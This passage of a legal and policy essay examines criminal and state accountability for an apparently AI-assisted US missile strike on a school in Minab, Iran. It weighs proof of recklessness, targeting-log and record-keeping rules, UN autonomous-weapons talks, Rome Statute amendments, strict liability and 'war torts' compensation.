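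Such a person could have worked at several points in the process. An officer who prepared the coordinates might have seen the date on the image. A reviewer might have asked for a newer one and given up when nobody answered. A commander might have known that staff were preparing the opening strikes from old files and told them to carry on. Each could have been reckless under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully", but the prosecutor would need different evidence against each.

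Just Security argues that command responsibility is unlikely to succeed unless someone had specifically warned the commanders about the wrong label. It says the Rome Statute requires a commander to have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it, but that is the Statute's test for civilian superiors, not military commanders. Applying the military test wouldn't help a prosecutor much, because nobody has yet shown that any subordinate committed a crime.

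The interval between the missiles could also be evidence. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first hit, or whether the later missiles were already on a fixed course. A Tomahawk flies at about the speed of an airliner and can take a long time to arrive from a distant ship, so a short gap between hits suggests that the missiles were in the air together and that all the launch decisions came before the first explosion. But some versions can receive new instructions in flight. If anyone watching the school recognised it after the first hit and could have diverted the next missile, that person would be in a far worse legal position than the officers who had relied on the old label.

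### The case for a dereliction charge

Dereliction of duty, the charge Just Security prefers, would not require a prosecutor to prove that anyone suspected a mistake. It fits the facts of Minab better than any other charge, but the failure to update the label may have lasted almost ten years. Several people may have held the relevant post in that time, and most military charges must be brought within five years. Many of the Defense Intelligence Agency's staff are civilians, and the charge doesn't cover them. A prosecutor would probably do better to charge an officer who accepted the old label in 2026 than an analyst who should have corrected it in 2017.

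That officer would reply that the agency was responsible for its own database. According to Just Security, American doctrine doesn't allow this excuse, because targeting officers must verify the data themselves. The defence might then show that everyone at headquarters routinely accepted the agency's labels, that commanders knew this and that the timetable left no time to verify them. It could also cite heavy reliance on AI. This defence might not defeat the charge, but it would direct attention towards whoever set the timetable.

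### The American position

Anzalone reports that President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike and later suggested that Iran had Tomahawks. Other senior officials, including Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, said that the United States would not "deliberately target" a school. The mission, however, found recklessness rather than deliberate targeting, and a person can be reckless about whether a building is a school without wanting to hit one.

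The Law of War Manual, the Pentagon's guide, offers a better defence. Kumar quotes its rule that forces may not attack a school unless the available information, "evaluated in good faith", indicates that it is a military objective. Under the manual, poor military judgement also does not by itself violate the duty to take precautions. Officers who had only the Defense Intelligence Agency's label could argue that it was the available information. A prosecutor could cite the manual's 2023 update, which requires forces to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information indicates otherwise. Much would depend on whether an old label counts as such information when a newer picture is easy to obtain.

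The military opened an inquiry in March under Army Regulation 15-6, which governs fact-finding inquiries ordered by commanders. A general from outside the chain of command leads it. Kumar reports that an unnamed official told NPR its purpose was to determine "not if this happened, but how this mistake happened". Investigators who start by assuming a mistake may not ask witnesses whether they had doubts about the building. Kumar notes that earlier American inquiries, from the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade onwards, focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate possible war crimes. In the Belgrade case, too, American forces reportedly relied on an outdated map.

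On 19 May the head of Central Command, Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Four months after the strike, the public still lacked a full explanation (Frankel, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*). On 13 July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The same month, CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of its intelligence. By then investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

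A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the UN report credible and noted that Trump had withdrawn the United States from the Human Rights Council in 2025. The withdrawal has no bearing on whether the report's findings are accurate. The Pentagon said only that its investigation was continuing. O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released any findings by 26 November.

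### The records that could settle it

The table lists the records that would most help distinguish an honest mistake from negligence, and negligence from recklessness. It names the most likely holders because the Pentagon has not said where the records are or whether they all exist.

| Record | Likely holder | Would suggest an honest mistake | Would suggest negligence | Would suggest recklessness |
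|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry for the site and its edit history | Defense Intelligence Agency | The entry carried a recent but false review date | The entry showed its age, and nobody checked | An officer remarked on its age and its dangers, then used it |
| Analysts' notes on the changes and lists of who received them | Defense Intelligence Agency or another intelligence agency | The notes never reached the targeting staff | The staff received them but did not open them | Someone preparing the strike read them |
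| Target file and a record of the images people opened | Central Command | The staff sought newer images but could not get any | Newer images were available, and nobody looked | An officer saw signs of civilian use and went ahead |
| No-strike list | Central Command | A careful search had missed the school | Staff made no list for Minab or forgot to consult it | Someone knew about the missing list or ignored an entry |
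| Maven's audit log | The Pentagon, perhaps with Palantir | The screen showed the site as current | A user overlooked a routine warning | A user read and dismissed a specific warning |
| Legal review | Central Command's lawyers | The lawyer received false assurances of a recent check | The lawyer never asked about the date | The lawyer raised the risk, and someone overruled the objection |
| Launch times and images of the damage | The Navy and Central Command | Nobody could have stopped the later missiles | Images arrived in time, but nobody examined them | Someone saw signs of a school and let the next missile continue |

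The analysts' notes are probably the most important evidence. If they stayed in a file that no targeting officer could open, the case for recklessness at Central Command would be much weaker. If an officer received one in January 2026 and replied to it, a prosecutor might be able to charge that officer. Service members' statements to the inquiry could also help, especially if investigators asked each of them when they first learned about the school.

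The American government or its contractors hold all of these records, so Congress and military prosecutors have the best chance of obtaining them.

American officials may have had reason to save Maven's logs on the day of the strike. PressTV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike on Minab* (2026) cites officials involved in the inquiry as saying that the United States knew within hours that it was responsible. PressTV is an Iranian state broadcaster with an obvious interest in the story, and learning the truth afterwards doesn't show that anyone suspected it beforehand. But if the report is accurate, the Pentagon would struggle to explain why any of the logs were missing.

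## Rules proposed to stop AI serving as an excuse

Good records of the Minab strike could settle most of the open questions about it, but nobody outside the American government can force the Pentagon to keep or release them. Lawyers and campaigners have proposed rules that would produce better evidence of what people knew, and other proposals would reduce the need to prove it. No treaty yet contains either kind of rule for decision-support systems, and the longest-running negotiations on military AI concern autonomous weapons.

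### The UN talks and their alternatives

Since 2013, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the convention's group of experts, covers systems that find, choose and attack targets without an operator taking part in those steps. The draft would not apply to the example strike, because the analyst and the commander both intervened.

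The draft would give a prosecutor little help, even for autonomous weapons. It says states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents and should provide understandable interfaces, train users and reduce automation bias, but it contains no duty to keep logs.

Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that participants in January noticed that wording on traceability had disappeared from the text. It was back by July, because the ICRC praises a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The experts adopted their final report on 4 September, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh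 Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The July draft is therefore a poor guide to what states accepted. Türkiye said, according to another United Nations transcript, that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standards.

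Human Rights Watch still considered the report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). At the Review Conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold describes how Russia and the United States gradually weakened the wording until, early on 21 November, Russia rejected even the word "negotiate" (*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

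The ICRC wants to restore a proposal that would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and military radars, because other objects can return to civilian use before the strike. It gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. A similar limit would be useful for decision-support systems, since it would stop them recommending a building merely because of how someone once used it. That limit might not have saved the school in Minab, though, because the database still labelled the building as part of a naval base.

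Other international texts do cover decision support, but none is binding. They include a 2023 Political Declaration led by the United States, a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024, and the documents of the REAIM summits on "responsible AI in the military domain". Only about 35 of the 85 countries at the February 2026 REAIM summit in Spain endorsed its final document, and the United States and China were not among them.

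US Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. As introduced, the bill would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation.

| Text | Does it cover decision-support systems? | What could help to prove a state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | No | Internal investigations of incidents |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, expressly | Methods, data sources and documents that defence staff can audit |
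| General Assembly resolution, December 2024 | Yes; it asks for states' views on military AI other than autonomous weapons | Nothing specific |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Yes | Staff should be able to understand and trace a system's outputs |
| AI Guardrails Act, as introduced | Not where a person approves each strike | Nothing specific |

Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, consider the international discussions too permissive. Writing for Article 36, a British campaign group, they want states to stop using AI to recommend targets until rules require traceability and openness about the harm these systems cause. A halt would remove the excuse that the computer recommended the target, but it would also stop the use of any system that makes fewer mistakes than the staff who would replace it. Guyot and Moyes reply that the pattern so far has been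 more attacks with very little human evaluation, and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh it. Their answer is reasonable when a government has published no error rates, but weaker if it has tested its system against human analysts and can show the results.

### Rules that would produce better evidence

Mandatory logging has the fewest opponents among lawyers, perhaps because its supporters leave the details open. The Asser Institute expects better decision logging to help investigators. Bo and colleagues urge states to identify which technical features make it easier or harder to trace a violation to a person. But an army might satisfy a general duty of "traceability" with design documents. To be useful in a criminal trial, a logging rule would have to cover what the screen displayed, what the user opened and clicked, and who changed the settings or warnings. An outside inspector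 would hold regular hashes (digital fingerprints) of the log, so that any later change could be detected.

Such a rule would remove much of the doubt about what the analyst saw. Armed forces can object that a stolen log would show an enemy how they choose targets, although they already store equally sensitive target files and the inspector would need only the hashes. A more serious problem is that if the law forbade using the system without a working recorder, a full disk could deprive soldiers under fire of a tool they needed. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, with a written account afterwards. That exception would not cover a strike chosen from a list of 60, with more than 20 minutes between the analyst's approval and the commander's review.

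The logs must also be kept long enough to serve as evidence. In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence of civilian harm begins only when someone sees signs of a crime. A better trigger for a preservation order, which is an instruction to stop deleting records, would be any credible report that a strike had killed civilians. Headquarters would then have to preserve its own logs and tell the supplier to do the same. Because such reports can take weeks or months to arrive, the logs of every strike would also need a long minimum storage period, so that they are not deleted before the order is issued. Five years would match the usual time limit for American military charges. Murder and crimes before the International Criminal Court have no time limit, so there is a case for indefinitely keeping the records of any strike known to have killed civilians. Storage would cost very little compared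 with the missiles.

Logs seldom record the reasons for a decision. Kate Devitt has proposed "advance control directives", in which a commander records the legal and operational intent before using an autonomous system. Zamani objects that a learning system might misread the directive or depart from it on a chaotic battlefield. This objection matters less for decision-support systems, because people can read the directive too. Suppose a directive said, "Do not approve a building from an image more than six months old without checking a newer one." An analyst who had read it and approved the clinic would find it hard to claim ignorance of the danger. If the commander had deleted that sentence from a draft, prosecutors would want to know why.

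A related proposal would require written reasons for each approval. Staff with 60 targets to review would soon paste in the same phrase, so it would be better to require a reason only when someone dismisses a warning or departs from the directive. If five of the 60 files had old images, the analyst would have to write five sentences. If a dishonest analyst wrote "urgent", the times in the log would contradict it, and the false reason could be useful evidence.

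The analyst would write the reason before the strike, as part of the job and before anyone suspected a crime. That would make it more like an entry in a ship's log than a forced confession, though the defence might call it one. Courts would still have to decide how far the right against self-incrimination protected explanations that the military demanded after the strike.

Naming a responsible officer for each system would help when knowledge of its problems is scattered among many people. The officer would receive the test results, user complaints and reports of earlier errors, and would have the power to suspend the system. A prosecutor could then show that one person had the warnings and the authority to act on them. The armed force might use the post to create a scapegoat, so an officer who can't switch the system off shouldn't have to sign for it. Even if the officer has that power,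 the signature would prove only a duty and perhaps notice of a problem, so it would help most with a charge of dereliction.

Governments could impose many of these requirements through contracts, without waiting for a treaty. A Stockholm International Peace Research Institute report, summarised by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, treats procurement as the stage at which armed forces specify how people and machines will interact. A contract could require the supplier to keep every version of the model, its test results and all user complaints for a fixed period, and to give them to investigators on request. However, the armed force writes the contract and may prefer not to have the records. Legislators could refuse to fund systems whose contracts lack these terms, but foreign prosecutors and victims' families would still have no right to enforce them.

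### When the records are missing

Better logging rules achieve little if a headquarters can ignore them without consequence. One possible consequence is an adverse inference, in which a court assumes that a missing record would have hurt the case of whoever failed to produce it.

This is easier to justify against a state than against a person. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice considered who was responsible for mines that had damaged two British warships in Albanian waters. Because Albania controlled the area, the judges allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But they drew no conclusion against Britain when it refused, on grounds of naval secrecy, to produce its own orders. The European Court of Human Rights has gone further in cases about deaths in custody, where it can require the authorities to explain events that only they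 know about.

A similar rule for air strikes would require the attacking state to show that it took feasible precautions, or to pay compensation. The state could object that some information really does need to stay secret. But it could let an independent judge read the log in private, so secrecy would be a weaker excuse for producing no evidence.

The same inference is much more dangerous in a criminal trial. Suppose logs go missing in 5% of the strikes where staff took proper precautions and in 20% of those where they didn't. If the other evidence suggests a 40% chance that the staff failed to take them, a missing log raises that chance to about 73%. That may be enough to order a state to pay compensation, but it is far too weak a basis for sending an analyst to prison. The missing log is also evidence only about precautions, and the analyst could have neglected them without suspecting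 that the building was a clinic.

Punishing an analyst for the headquarters' bad record-keeping would conflict with the presumption of innocence, and the missing entries might have supported the defence. Under American court-martial rules, if lost evidence is essential to a fair trial and nothing can replace it, the judge must grant relief or halt the case, provided the accused was not to blame for the loss. But if the analyst personally deleted the log, a court may treat the deletion as evidence of guilt, though the analyst might have been hiding carelessness or a shared password.

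Shifting the burden of proof to a defendant is even harder to justify. Cho's proposed presumption that commanders were reckless unless they can show due diligence conflicts with Article 67 of the Rome Statute. National courts have slightly more freedom to use such presumptions. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted them in criminal law within reasonable limits that respect the rights of the defence. A milder rule would require the accused only to point to some evidence that they relied on the system, and the prosecutor would then have to disprove that reliance. This would be fairer but would change little, because an analyst could meet the requirement by testifying that they believed the system's score.

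A separate record-keeping offence avoids most of these problems. The prosecutor would have to prove that the accused had a duty to keep the log and knowingly failed to keep it, but nothing about the clinic. American financial law has a useful model. After the auditors of the energy company Enron shredded documents, Congress passed a law in 2002 requiring auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years. Knowingly and wilfully breaking that rule can bring up to ten years in prison, even if the audit was honest.

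For targeting, the offence should cover two kinds of conduct with different penalties. Someone who deletes a log to obstruct an investigation deserves severe punishment, which existing obstruction laws often allow. An officer who knowingly runs a system with its recorder off has done something less serious, but existing law is less likely to cover it. A careless technician who lets a disk fill up probably deserves only discipline.

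If the penalty for deleting a log were too low, a guilty officer might do better to delete it and accept a short sentence. Raising the penalty to the level for a war crime would punish people for a killing that nobody had proved they committed. No penalty fully avoids both problems. Sending copies of the log elsewhere every few minutes would help more, because officers would then gain little by deleting the original.

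### Changing what a prosecutor must prove

Even with better evidence, a court cannot convict an analyst who was only reckless if its law requires near-certain knowledge. Bo and colleagues want states to clarify what intent, knowledge and care they require of people who develop and use autonomous weapons. For the International Criminal Court, the most important change would be to make recklessness enough to convict someone of attacking civilians.

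States could do this in three ways:

- Amending Article 30 would change the default mental element for every crime in the Statute that relies on it. Seven-eighths of the members, more than a hundred states, would have to ratify the change, which would then bind all of them.
- Amending Article 8 could create a narrower war crime. It would take effect only for members that accepted it, and the Court could not apply it to the nationals or territory of other members.
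- Amending the *Elements of Crimes* would need only a two-thirds vote, but the elements must be consistent with the Statute. Defendants would argue that a lower standard was not.

An amendment to Article 8 seems the best of these. It could cover anyone who attacks a person or building while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk that the target itself is civilian. That wording would leave incidental deaths to the proportionality rule, which avoids the main objection to a general recklessness standard. The states that fight the most wars are the most likely to reject the amendment, and some of them are not members of the Court anyway. The Court also could not apply the amendment to earlier strikes, because Article 24 rules out retroactive liability.

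This reform would lower the mental standard for conviction to fit what a blameworthy analyst was likely thinking. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the analyst saw the risk.

An offence of deploying an untested system would shift the question of intent to an earlier decision, usually made by someone more senior. According to Zamani, Marta Bo has argued for liability based on negligent supervision and reckless reliance on opaque systems. Bo also writes for the Asser Institute that failing to configure a targeting system to use recent data would alone breach the duty to take precautions. The offence could build on both ideas. The prosecutor would have to show that an officer authorised the system knowing that nobody had tested it under the conditions in which it would be used. Test reports and approval forms could prove this even if the analyst remembered nothing.

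An officer could meet a testing requirement by ordering a worthless test, so the law would have to specify what a test must include, such as old images, protected buildings and a sample of independently checked targets. The law should also cover officers who authorise a system that has failed its test. Software can recommend thousands of targets in a week, so a fault in it can do far more damage than an unreliable informant. That is a reason to test it even though, as armed forces might complain, nobody demands such tests of informants or human analysts. Governments already require proof that aircraft are safe before airlines can fly them.

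The UN experts' December draft says that states "should" test autonomous weapons, including through realistic simulations, but it creates no offence and does not cover decision-support systems. Some national offences, such as dereliction of duty in the United States, might already apply to an officer who neglected a duty to test. A conviction would be for endangering civilians and would not establish that the officer intended, or even foresaw, the attack on the clinic.

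Strict criminal liability would go much further, making an accused person guilty because the strike hit a clinic, whatever they believed. Scharf and Bazzy name the legal scholars Mia Swart, Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake as supporters of strict liability, but reject it themselves and prefer to adapt existing doctrines. Strict liability would stop people blaming the computer, but it would also send an analyst to prison for an honest mistake that any careful colleague would have made. Many countries already have strict liability offences, for example in food safety, but those mostly carry fines, while a war crime carries a long sentence and lasting disgrace.

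If the strict rule applied only to strikes planned with AI, it could also encourage commanders to escape it by going back to old photographs, even if that method killed more civilians. Applying the rule to every strike would remove this incentive, but it would also make soldiers criminals for unavoidable mistakes.

Zamani describes several variations. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, proposes strict or risk-based collective liability for people who design, deploy or supervise a system, if they were aware of foreseeable harm. That condition means the liability is not really strict, because the prosecutor must still prove what somebody knew. The legal scholar Alice Giannini would accept systemic indifference to civilian harm in place of intent. This could work well against a state or company, but an institution's indifference does not show what was in one officer's mind. Gabriel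 Hallevy, another legal scholar, would hold some systems criminally liable themselves, much as the law treats corporations. Punishing software would deter nobody unless the punishment fell on its owners, and deleting the software could destroy evidence against the people who used it.

### Compensation without proof of intent

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed "war torts" in 2016 as a response to autonomous weapons. A tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to civilian harm in war generally, including harm from lawful attacks. The state would pay, and war-crimes trials would continue separately.

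Under this scheme, the families of the 22 people killed in the clinic would have to prove that the state's missile caused the deaths and that the victims were civilians, but they would not need the targeting log. For Minab, the missile fragments and the video of a Tomahawk might have been enough evidence within weeks.

War torts do not require proof of intent, which is an advantage for compensation because a child's medical bills are the same whether the analyst was reckless or honestly mistaken. The scheme would also cover strikes planned without AI, so an armed force could not reduce what it owes by choosing not to use AI.

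At present, a state that kills civilians in a strike often pays nothing, or makes a voluntary payment on its own terms, as Germany did after the Kunduz tanker strike. The American Foreign Claims Act excludes claims arising from combat. Requiring payment would demand more of states, though critics can object that it puts a price on killing civilians, which a rich state could easily pay. A defender who hides fighters among civilians poses a harder problem, because the attacker would pay for deaths that the defender partly caused. An international claims body could divide the cost between them, but it would first need evidence from a war zone and cooperation from both sides.

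Governments have accepted liability without fault for other dangerous activities. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for the damage it causes on the ground, even if nobody was careless. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars. But states rarely expect their satellites to damage another country, while states that fight wars do expect to kill civilians. War torts are still an academic proposal and will probably remain one for a long time unless some states first accept the scheme for their own forces.

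### Which proposals deal with intent

The last column describes the law for decision-support systems.

| Proposal | What would become easier to prove | Does it deal with intent? | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory logs, with long storage | What the user saw and did | Yes, by supplying evidence | No treaty duty; some national rules cover parts |
| Written reasons for dismissing a warning | That the user noticed it, and the reason they gave | Yes, by supplying evidence | An armed force could adopt it now |
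| A named responsible officer | Who received warnings and could act | Partly | An armed force could adopt it now |
| Contract terms on supplier records | Which version ran, and which faults were known | Partly | Depends on the contract |
| Adverse inference against a state | That precautions were inadequate | No | Some courts allow it in other cases |
| A record-keeping offence | That someone knowingly failed to keep the log | No, it punishes different conduct | Existing law mainly covers destruction |
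| Recklessness in the Rome Statute | The crime itself, once awareness of the risk is shown | Yes, by lowering the standard | Would need an amendment |
| An offence of deploying an untested system | That an officer knew of the missing test | No, it concerns an earlier decision | Some national duties come close |
| Strict criminal liability | Guilt, from the result of the strike | No, it removes the question | Incompatible with Article 30 as a default rule |
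| War torts | The state's duty to pay | No, it removes the question | Academic proposal |

### The example strike under three of the rules

The most useful combination would be a protected log that includes written reasons for dismissing warnings, an offence of knowingly running the system without that log, and compensation from the state. None of these requires a court to presume anyone's guilt.

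Suppose first that the analyst never noticed the small warning. The new rule would have made it almost impossible to miss, because the system would not have accepted the approval until the analyst opened the newer image or typed a reason for not opening it. If the newer image had also been misleading, the log would support the analyst's claim of an honest mistake, and there would probably be no criminal case. The families would still receive compensation.

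If the analyst had suspected that the building was a clinic and typed "urgent", the prosecutor would have evidence of the warning, the analyst's decision to dismiss it, and a stated reason that the rest of the log contradicted. The case would be strong under the Yugoslavia tribunal's reading of "wilfully", but it would probably still fail at the International Criminal Court without an amendment.

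The commander's position could change more than the analyst's. Suppose the list of 60 began with the targets whose warnings the analyst had dismissed, and gave the analyst's reasons beside them. The commander could not review 60 files in three minutes but could read five sentences. A commander who then approved all 60 could no longer say that the problem was hidden in the list, and a prosecutor could ask why "urgent" seemed reason enough to bomb a building that might have changed hands.

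If a colonel ordered an AI targeting system's log switched off to speed up the work, nobody could later prove what the analyst had read before a strike, and a war-crimes charge might fail against everyone involved. But if running the system without a log were itself a crime, the colonel could go to prison for that, with the order as evidence.

The rule on reasons might also have prevented the strike. Opening the newer image would take one click, less work than typing a reason for not opening it, and the image might have shown the clinic.
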